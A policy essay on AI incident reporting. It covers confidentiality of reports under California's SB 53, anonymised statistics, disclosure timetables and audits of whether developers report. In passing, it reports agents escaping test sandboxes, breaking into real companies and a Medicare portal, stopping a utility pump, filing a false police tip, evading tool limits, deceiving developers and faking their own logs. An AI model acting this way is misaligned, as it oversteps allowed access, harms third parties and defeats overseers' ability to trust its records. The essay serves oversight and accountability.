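A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse an ordinary request, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the agency or the company to produce the document in a lawsuit. SB 53's clause refers only to the Public Records Act, so the patient's lawyer could still ask a judge for the developer's report. That is the right result for a serious incident, although the lawyer has to file a lawsuit first and a journalist can't use this route.

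A near-miss report needs both an exemption from public-records laws and a privilege against use in lawsuits. A litigant could subpoena a report that had only the exemption, or file a records request, as anyone can, for one that had only the privilege. The federal law that protects hospital safety reports provides both protections. A clause that preserves existing privileges, such as CIRCIA's provision that sending a report doesn't waive any privilege, is not enough because an engineer's account may never have been privileged.

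CIRCIA therefore has a separate rule for lawsuits. Litigants cannot use a company's report, or papers written solely to prepare it, as evidence or obtain them in discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. They can still obtain and use logs and emails that exist for other reasons.

If the custodian is a private non-profit, public-records laws generally don't apply to it, so it mainly needs protection from subpoenas. But if it shared a report with a public agency, the agency's copy could become a public record.

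### A drafting checklist

- List every document that the exemption covers, including attachments, follow-up emails, interview notes and the custodian's analysis.
- Cover reports sent in good faith even if the event later turns out to belong in the other tier.
- For near-misses, forbid release. For serious incidents, let officials release a report early when the public needs it.
- Cover every authority that may receive a report, including the police in an emergency. Forward near-miss reports only to governments that can give the same protection.
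- For serious incidents, exempt named fields and release the rest when the investigation ends, with a fixed latest date.
- Give security details an expiry date, and make the developer justify any extension.
- Protect the identities of reporters and victims without a time limit, and delete reporters' names from near-miss files as soon as the custodian no longer needs them.
- Allow urgent warnings that leave out the company's name where possible.
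- Keep the regulator's responses to warnings open to requests, with identifying details removed.
- Deal with subpoenas and evidence in a separate clause, and leave the company's original logs available to courts.
- Check every cross-reference against the final numbering of the bill.

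## Publishing delayed, anonymised summaries

SB 53 exempts incident reports from records requests. Instead, from 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. CalMatters (2025) expected the report to clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not to identify which models pose the threat.

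In the text published by CounselStack, the clause covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous edition. Cal OES doesn't have to review the public's reports, so an incident that only a nurse reported might never enter the total. The clause also doesn't require Cal OES to publish anything. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have had the attorney general publish a summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. The public will probably see the Cal OES report anyway, because SB 53 doesn't exempt it from records requests.

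Cal OES must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from publishing. It doesn't have to explain what it removed, although developers must do so when they redact their published safety frameworks. A one-page report could mean that little happened or that Cal OES removed most of the material. Cal OES could remove that doubt, at almost no risk, by stating how many incidents it had not described.

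It appears that no summary had been published by early December 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of agency reports, gives the due date as 1 January 2027 and shows nothing filed. Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers confidential submission but doesn't give a format for the summary.

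The first edition may cover few incidents. It will probably omit the Hugging Face breach because Cal OES said it fell below the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but few of these probably met SB 53's definitions.

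Other jurisdictions offer few examples to copy. According to GovAI, the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents across the industry. New York's Department of Financial Services may add publication requirements, and Illinois will make developers publish redacted audits, but neither step would necessarily produce a summary of incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both states' laws, so California's first summary could become their model.

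### How a table identifies a company

Suppose that six frontier developers send Cal OES four reports in 2027. One concerns the water utility case, in which a test agent stopped a pump in March and a dialysis patient was injured. The other three concern models that deceived their developers. Cal OES removes the names and sorts the reports by kind and quarter:

| Kind of incident | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
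|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, with injury | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control, with injury | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deception | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A reader with no other information has a one-in-six chance of guessing which developer lost control of its agent. Once a local newspaper names the developer whose agent stopped the pump, the reader can match the story to the only table entry that fits, and also learn that the company reported the event and classed it as a loss of control. Any further column would reveal more. For example, developers must tell Cal OES whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and if the table included that answer, readers could link it to the named company.

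A count of zero can be just as revealing. If the summary listed no loss-of-control incidents for the first quarter, people who had read about the injury in the newspaper would suspect that the developer had not reported it, or that Cal OES had decided it didn't qualify.

Identifying who was responsible for the pump incident does little harm, since a patient was hurt and the public has a good claim to know. The deception reports are more delicate because nobody was injured and the details may be sensitive. Companies' own announcements can also help readers match these reports to developers. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes disclosures that OpenAI made under its own name. If a developer announced one of last quarter's two deceptions, its rivals would know that the other was still unattributed, and the developer would know whether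 that one was also its own.

### Hiding small numbers

Agencies that publish health statistics often hide any count below a minimum, such as 5 or 11, so that nobody can identify a patient. Either minimum would hide every figure in this table except the zeros, including the yearly total of 4.

If Cal OES left the zeros in place, the loss-of-control row would have blanks for the first quarter and the yearly total and zeros everywhere else, and the newspaper's readers would know what the blanks stood for. Cal OES would have to hide the zeros as well, and the whole table would then show only that there had been fewer than five incidents.

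Coarser categories don't help much. If Cal OES dropped the quarters and divided the year's incidents only by whether anyone was hurt, the figures would be 1 and 3. Pooling several years of reports works better but takes longer. The next table assumes four reports like these every year.

| Figure | Reaches 5 | Reaches 11 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | After 2 years, at 8 | After 3 years, at 12 |
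| Deception | After 2 years, at 6 | After 4 years, at 12 |
| Loss of control, with injury | After 5 years, at 5 | After 11 years, at 11 |

The deception figure would have to come out even later than these dates. After two years, Cal OES could not publish both the total of 8 and the 6 deceptions, because anyone could subtract one from the other and find the 2 losses of control. It would have to hold back the breakdown for five years under the lower minimum and 11 years under the higher one, and by then nobody would be using the models the lesson concerns.

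Successive editions create the same problem. If one edition gives a two-year total of 8 and the next a three-year total of 12, readers can work out that the third year had 4. Cal OES could avoid this by publishing totals for blocks of years that don't overlap, but that fits badly with a duty to report on each year's incidents.

A minimum number of reports is the wrong safeguard here. It works for patient data because readers can't list the patients, but anyone who follows the industry can list the frontier developers. A minimum of five would allow a summary of five reports from a single company, which could expose that company completely, but would block a total of four reports from four companies, even though that total alone wouldn't identify any of them.

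Cal OES should count developers instead, and publish a breakdown only when each figure includes reports from at least three of them. If a figure covered only two, either could subtract its own reports and learn how many the other had filed. Cal OES could publish the yearly total however small it was. In the example, it would publish the total of 4 without a breakdown, because only one developer lost control of a model.

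Collecting more reports would help more than improving the statistical methods. California's November recommendations include expanding safety incident reporting, though they are only proposals. A confidential tier would help most. If a custodian received the 600 near-miss reports a year estimated earlier and sorted them by four kinds and four quarters, each combination would average about 38 reports. Aggregated statistics therefore suit near-misses much better than rare serious incidents, but California's law requires them for serious incidents, and the state doesn't systematically collect near-miss reports.

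### Detail against privacy

*Beyond Predictable Paths* treats the same problem as a question of how finely to sort incidents. It recommends that standardised reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. Categories that are too broad hide differences that matter, but when they are too narrow, a rare combination can identify the company, or the privacy protection method can erase that combination from the data.

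"Sandbox escape" is a safe category, but it is too vague for an engineer to know what to fix. She could learn a great deal from "Coding agent escaped through the service that downloads software packages while monitoring was off", but she might also be able to identify the rival involved. The paper sets no minimum size for a category, and no single number would suit both six developers and several thousand businesses that use agents.

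Differential privacy, one family of methods it mentions, adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can be confident what any one contributor supplied. The noise must be large enough to mask the biggest contribution a single developer could make. In a standard version, its scale is that contribution divided by a privacy setting called epsilon. If one developer might account for three reports and epsilon is 1, the scale is 3/1 = 3, and the chance that the published total is off by four or more is e^(−4/3), or about 26%. An error of four could turn a true total of 4 into 0 or 8, but it would hardly matter for a total of 600 near-misses.

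Publishing only totals also leaves the system open to attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone who knows the publication rules could submit crafted reports and combine them with the published figures to work out a competitor's incident. Suppose Cal OES hides every figure below 5, and a company suspects that a rival has reported a loss of control. The company submits four false reports through the channel for the public. If the summary then shows 5 incidents, the company can tell that one of them was real.

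SB 53 offers a partial defence because the summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. But the law doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, so Cal OES should include a report from the public only after confirming that the event happened.

The paper's most useful suggestion is to vary the level of detail by reader, because the public, a court and engineers trying to reproduce an incident need different versions. For example, a developer that runs the same sandbox can receive the technical account in confidence, while the public gets a one-sentence summary.

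### Choosing a format

Incident counts are easy to produce and compare from year to year, but hard to interpret alone. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rising count can reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more complete reporting. Their best example is self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions and the state also has figures for miles driven. A summary of AI incidents would need a similar measure of use, such as the total number of agent runs across all developers.

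Abraham and colleagues also propose a format that doesn't require publishing counts. A panel of experts with access to the confidential figures would place each type of incident in one of six phases, beginning with "no evidenced occurrence" and including "rapid expansion and unmitigated" and "rare and mitigated". Cal OES could then tell the Legislature that deception by models was still rare, or that it was growing faster than the use of models, without revealing how many reports came from whom.

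Such verdicts are very influential, though. When a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline four days later attributed a similar finding to a "study". A panel would have to publish its reasoning and doubts along with the label. The researchers found that statistical models could not determine the phases without expert judgement.

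Narrative lessons are better than counts for preventing a repeat, and GovAI wants reporting regimes to ensure that developers share lessons across the industry. An account of the water utility case that mentioned the pump, the 40-minute stoppage and the dialysis patient would identify the company at once. The custodian could instead write: "A test agent could not load its practice control panel, so it found a real one and used it. Developers should end the test when a practice system fails, and block live systems at the network level."

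The shorter version keeps the cause and the remedy but leaves out the injury, which is what might persuade a busy manager to spend money on the problem. Once several failures of this type have hurt people, the custodian could restore some of that force by saying so. *Beyond Predictable Paths* advises avoiding free text, which makes sense for standard forms, where an engineer may type something revealing. The advice is less persuasive for a lesson that an analyst has written afresh.

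California may have trouble using this format, because SB 53 calls for aggregated information and an account of one incident isn't aggregated. Cal OES could describe a pattern that several incidents share, but the example year had only one loss-of-control incident.

An annual report can't replace urgent alerts. If Cal OES reviewed an incident on 2 January 2027, the summary containing it would be due 364 days later. Urgent alerts go to the people running a dangerous tool so they know what to switch off, much as NASA sends alerts to airports and airlines. The alerts can omit the company's name and the method of escape.

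The best format for serious incidents is a report that names the developer and is published after a delay. This lets the public compare what the developer told regulators with what it told everyone else. Naming companies may push them to improve, but it also gives them a reason to argue that an event didn't qualify as serious.

Delaying a report doesn't make it anonymous. Readers will still be able to find the newspaper story about the pump in 2030. A delay gives developers time to fix a flaw and investigators time to correct early mistakes, so it suits reports that will eventually include names. Near-miss reports need their identifying details removed no matter how late they are published.

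### A timetable by content

SB 53's exclusions already provide some basis for different delays, since the cybersecurity reason for secrecy usually ends once everyone has fixed the flaw. But each edition covers incidents reviewed since the last one. If Cal OES leaves out a description in January 2028 because the flaw hasn't been fixed, it doesn't have to publish the description in 2029. The Legislature should require later editions to include withheld material once the reason for secrecy has ended.

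A legislature or custodian could start from these periods. They are judgements, since no AI regime has yet tried them.

| Content | Who receives it | When | Company named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about an open flaw | Known users of the affected tool | Within a day of confirming the flaw | No |
| Method of exploiting an open flaw | Only those who need it for a fix | Immediately; the custodian reviews secrecy every 90 days | No |
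| Explanation of a fixed flaw | Public | 30 days after the last known user confirms the fix | No |
| Developer, date and harm in a serious incident | Public | When the investigation ends, or after a year if it is still open | Yes |
| Lessons from near-misses | Public | Quarterly, in batches, without exact dates | No |
| Total number of serious incidents | Public | Every year | No |
| Breakdown of that total | Public | When three developers stand behind each figure | No |

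In the water utility case, the developer reports to the state on 16 March 2027, and a warning goes out the next day to others that use the same test setup. If the last of them confirms a fix on 10 May, the public explanation of the flaw would appear on 9 June. If the investigation ended on 30 September, that is when the state would publish the developer's name, the date and the injury. If it were still open on 16 March 2028, the state would publish them then.

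If a flaw went unfixed, its technical description could remain secret until March 2030, the expiry date suggested earlier for the records exemption. That could reward a company for not fixing its product. After the first 90 days, the custodian should therefore be able to announce that a named tool has an unfixed flaw, without explaining how to exploit it. If only one developer uses the tool, the announcement would identify that developer, so the custodian should go to the regulator first.

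The June explanation would come out almost four months before the name was officially published, and anyone who had read the local newspaper could connect the two. That is tolerable for a serious incident because the name is due to be published anyway. If the pump had kept running and nobody had been hurt, the custodian should leave out any mention of the water utility and publish the fix in a batch with lessons from other developers.

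## Checking whether the regime works

If Cal OES received no reports of critical safety incidents next year, nobody could tell from that number whether California's developers had been safe or silent. An overseer, such as a legislative committee or a state auditor, needs measures that would distinguish the two:

- the share of known incidents that the regulator heard about first through the regime;
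- the delay between a company's discovery of an incident and its report;
- the number of near-miss reports for each serious one;
- the share of reports that led to a verified fix.

### Who heard first

To calculate the share of incidents that reached the regulator first, the overseer lists every known incident, however it came to light, and checks when the regulator received a report of each. If the regulator learns of most incidents from newspapers, the regime isn't giving it the reports it needs.

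Seven episodes from 2026 allow a rough test of the regime. Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, was the first to announce it. On 30 July, Anthropic announced three break-ins by its own models. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, published an account of its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mission Local reported that Reuters had tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

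The *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. The Australian government announced the breach of its Medicare statistics portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites. One was a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who had put out a statement while the company's report was still pending (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

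Only one of the seven, the Hugging Face breach, is publicly known to have been reported under an AI incident law. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but probably after Hugging Face had announced it, so the score appears to be zero out of seven.

That doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. The overseer should therefore calculate the share twice, once for all known incidents and once for those the law covered. If the share is low for all incidents but high for covered ones, companies are obeying a law that requires too little. California's share for covered incidents can't be calculated yet, because the law doesn't clearly cover any publicly known incident.

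This score may also be too low when calculated from public information, since Cal OES could hold confidential reports that nobody outside government has seen. Only an overseer with access to the files can calculate it accurately. The overseer should also record how long before public disclosure the regulator learned of each incident. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by filing a report an hour before its press release.

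### How long companies waited

The Medicare breach has the best-documented timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September.

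OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the breach and for its response. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

Google's delay is harder to measure. The Gemini break-ins happened in May during tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for several developers. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The public therefore found out nearly two months after Google did. Google's security team contacted the affected companies, but these dates don't show how long those companies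 waited.

The unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

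The dates for the false police tip come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and the dates for Anthropic's break-ins from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Episode | Happened | Company knew | Told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
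| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Gemini's three break-ins | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September |

If the law had required companies to report these events, and they had told the regulator the day they first told a victim, Anthropic's three days for the break-ins would have roughly met New York's 72-hour limit. Its nine days for the police tip would have met only California's 15-day limit, and OpenAI's 29 days would have missed both.

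Companies took longer to discover these events than to report them. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 to find the false tip. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and most of that delay was in detection. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time to discovery, and a company that rarely checks its logs will discover few incidents. Hoefer points out that the police case involves at least three time periods, so a single figure for "delay" would hide how long each one lasted.

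The recipient can be slow too. Services Australia's staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. An overseer should therefore ask for four dates on every report: when the event happened, when the company first noticed signs of it, when the company reported it, and when an official acted on it.

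### Near-misses and fixes

The ratio of near-miss reports to serious ones is mainly useful for spotting changes. Suppose a regime receives 600 near-miss reports and four serious ones in its first year, a ratio of 150 to one. The next year, serious reports stay at four but near-miss reports fall to 80, a ratio of 20 to one. Developers may have prevented most near-misses without reducing serious incidents, but it is more likely that engineers have stopped trusting the custodian, especially if companies ran more agents that year.

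No single ratio of near-miss reports to serious reports is correct, given how widely the estimates from medicine vary. Developers could also easily meet a target by filing trivial near-miss reports. The ratio is undefined in a year with no serious reports, so the overseer needs to see both counts. Comparing companies may be more informative. A developer that files two serious reports and no near-misses probably has a problem with its monitoring or its culture.

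The share of reports that led to a verified fix measures whether anyone learned from them. For example, a custodian might send developers 40 warnings. If the developers plan fixes for 25 and an outsider confirms that ten of those fixes work, the share is 10/40, or 25%. Counting planned fixes would give 63%. Irregular's statement that it had resolved all known issues "weeks ago" would count as a plan until someone else had tested its environments.

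The overseer should also count how often a cause recurs after its first appearance, even if nobody noticed it the first time. Irregular's spokesperson said the Gemini break-ins involved the same security issues as the incidents at other developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of Anthropic's incidents to January. Nobody had noticed that break-in. If someone had, and Irregular had corrected its setup, Gemini might not have been able to reach the three companies in May.

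### Estimating what is missing

The measures so far cover only incidents that somebody knows about. Comparing two independent lists of known incidents gives an estimate of how many remain unknown. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Call the number of incidents on the regulator's list n1, the number on another list n2, and the number on both m. If the lists are independent, the regulator's share of the second list (m/n2) should be about the same as its share of all incidents (n1/N). Rearranging gives the total:

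N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the regulator has reports of 40 incidents. Researchers compile a list of 30 incidents from victims and the operators of websites that agents attacked, 12 of which the regulator also has. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, so the regulator has captured roughly 40% of incidents. The two sources together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are in neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small, and a standard 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130.

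The estimate is too low when an incident's presence on one list makes it more likely to be on the other. Suppose the researchers also read the companies' press releases, and as a result 24 of their 30 incidents match the regulator's. The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The lists contain 46 different incidents between them, so only four seem to be missing, even though the true total is still 100. Severity can have the same effect, since a dramatic break-in is more likely to reach both lists than a quiet one. If the two lists tend to cover different kinds of incident, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

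Most current lists of AI incidents are linked in this way. The OECD's monitor finds incidents through reputable news media, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. It lists Anthropic's break-ins in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the press knew about them because Anthropic had announced them. Comparing the monitor with companies' disclosures would therefore make reporting look almost complete. The disclosures are also linked to each other. Anthropic started its July review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

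Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The wider search found the same four and nothing else of similar severity. Treating the first scan and the wider search as two lists gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none are missing. But the same company designed both searches, already knew what the incidents looked like, and relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both searches could have missed the same incidents.

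Victims could supply a more independent list of incidents, but they often don't know they are victims. Anthropic said that the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Operators of shared infrastructure may be better at detecting incidents. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour without notice from Anthropic. But PyPI couldn't necessarily tell that an AI agent had uploaded it, so GovAI's proposal for more reliable attribution of agents would help overseers count incidents.

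The overseer also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. If the custodian has removed every identifying detail, the overseer will miss matches, making m too small and the estimate too high. The custodian could do the matching itself before de-identifying the reports, and give the overseer only the three totals.

### What hospitals missed

A random sample solves the problem of linked lists, because chance determines what is in it. The inspector general of the US health department has twice used one to test hospitals.

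For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general used a random sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors had already reviewed these patients' records and identified cases in which medical care had harmed them. Investigators asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those cases and estimated that the reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm. Staff had not considered most of the missing events reportable.

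A companion memo the same year estimated that 12% of the harmful events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only 1% to the states, or about one in 12 of those they should have. The inspector general thought hospitals had more often failed to identify these events than concealed them.

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) applied the same approach to patients discharged in October 2018. The hospitals had captured about half of the harm. They investigated few of the events they captured and made safety improvements after even fewer. The rise from 14% to about half may not reflect progress, because the studies used different samples ten years apart and hospitals may have changed how they record harm in between. Even at the higher rate, a regulator relying on hospitals' own files would miss about half of the harm.

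An overseer could test AI developers in much the same way, by drawing a random sample of agent logs, having outsiders look for incidents, and checking whether the company had reported them. Agents' logs can be more complete than medical records, but serious incidents are far rarer. Anthropic's first three break-ins involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

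The auditor would therefore need to filter the logs first. In Anthropic's wider search, an automatic filter reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An outside auditor could use another company's model for the review and have people check a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected. Without that sample, the audit would measure only what the filter could find.

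### Making silence harder

None of these checks is possible if the logs have been deleted. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, and Anthropic found its January break-in after about seven months. If the companies had deleted their logs after 30 days, they might not have found either incident. The EU AI Act's minimum of six months for keeping logs is shorter than the seven months Anthropic took, so a law should require developers to keep agent logs for at least a year.

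A law that follows GovAI's proposal on data preservation could borrow from October's voluntary federal guidance. According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root cause analysis and stronger controls before the system restarts. Tamper resistance matters because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve the organisational context, such as who approved a change and how staff escalated a concern. They note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, but those are much weaker for a developer's internal tests, which may have no outside users.

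The EU's regime doesn't require the independent investigations that GovAI wants. Even preparing for such an investigation can reveal problems. Anthropic found transcripts that its first scan had missed while it was assembling material to share with METR. By contrast, OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation left what Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, called an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when". An overseer needs to know when a company learned of a problem to measure the delay, so the law should include those dates in the scope of every investigation.

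Audits should also cover decisions *not* to report. Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that it hadn't disclosed the Gemini break-ins because it didn't consider them an example of misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). It called them "mistaken identity" and said the model had stopped each time, which may well be accurate. Anthropic, whose break-ins involved the same evaluator, also thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them six days after finding them. Nobody outside Google could question its decision until a newspaper heard about the break-ins.

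A developer should keep a short record of every event it considers reporting and decides not to, with the facts known at the time, the legal test it applied and the name of the person who decided. An auditor could then check a random sample. If a company had 400 such records and the auditor found five wrong decisions in a sample of 50, the 10% error rate would suggest about 40 unreported incidents in total. The plausible range is about 13 to 87, but even 13 would justify checking the other 350 records. Illinois could include this check in the independent audits that large developers must commission from 2028.

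Penalties for hiding an incident have to account for how rarely hidden incidents are discovered. Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $2 million in legal costs and lost business, and one hidden incident in five is eventually discovered. A fine then has to exceed $2 million / 0.2 = $10 million to outweigh the saving, which is ten times California's maximum for a violation. If audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, any fine above $4 million would be enough. Better auditing can therefore partly compensate for a low maximum fine.

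A penalty that applied only to incidents a developer knew about would reward it for not looking for them. The law should also fine developers that fail to monitor their agents or that delete the required logs. The size of the fine should depend on how the incident became known. A developer that reports an incident two weeks late should pay much less than one that says nothing until a journalist asks about it.
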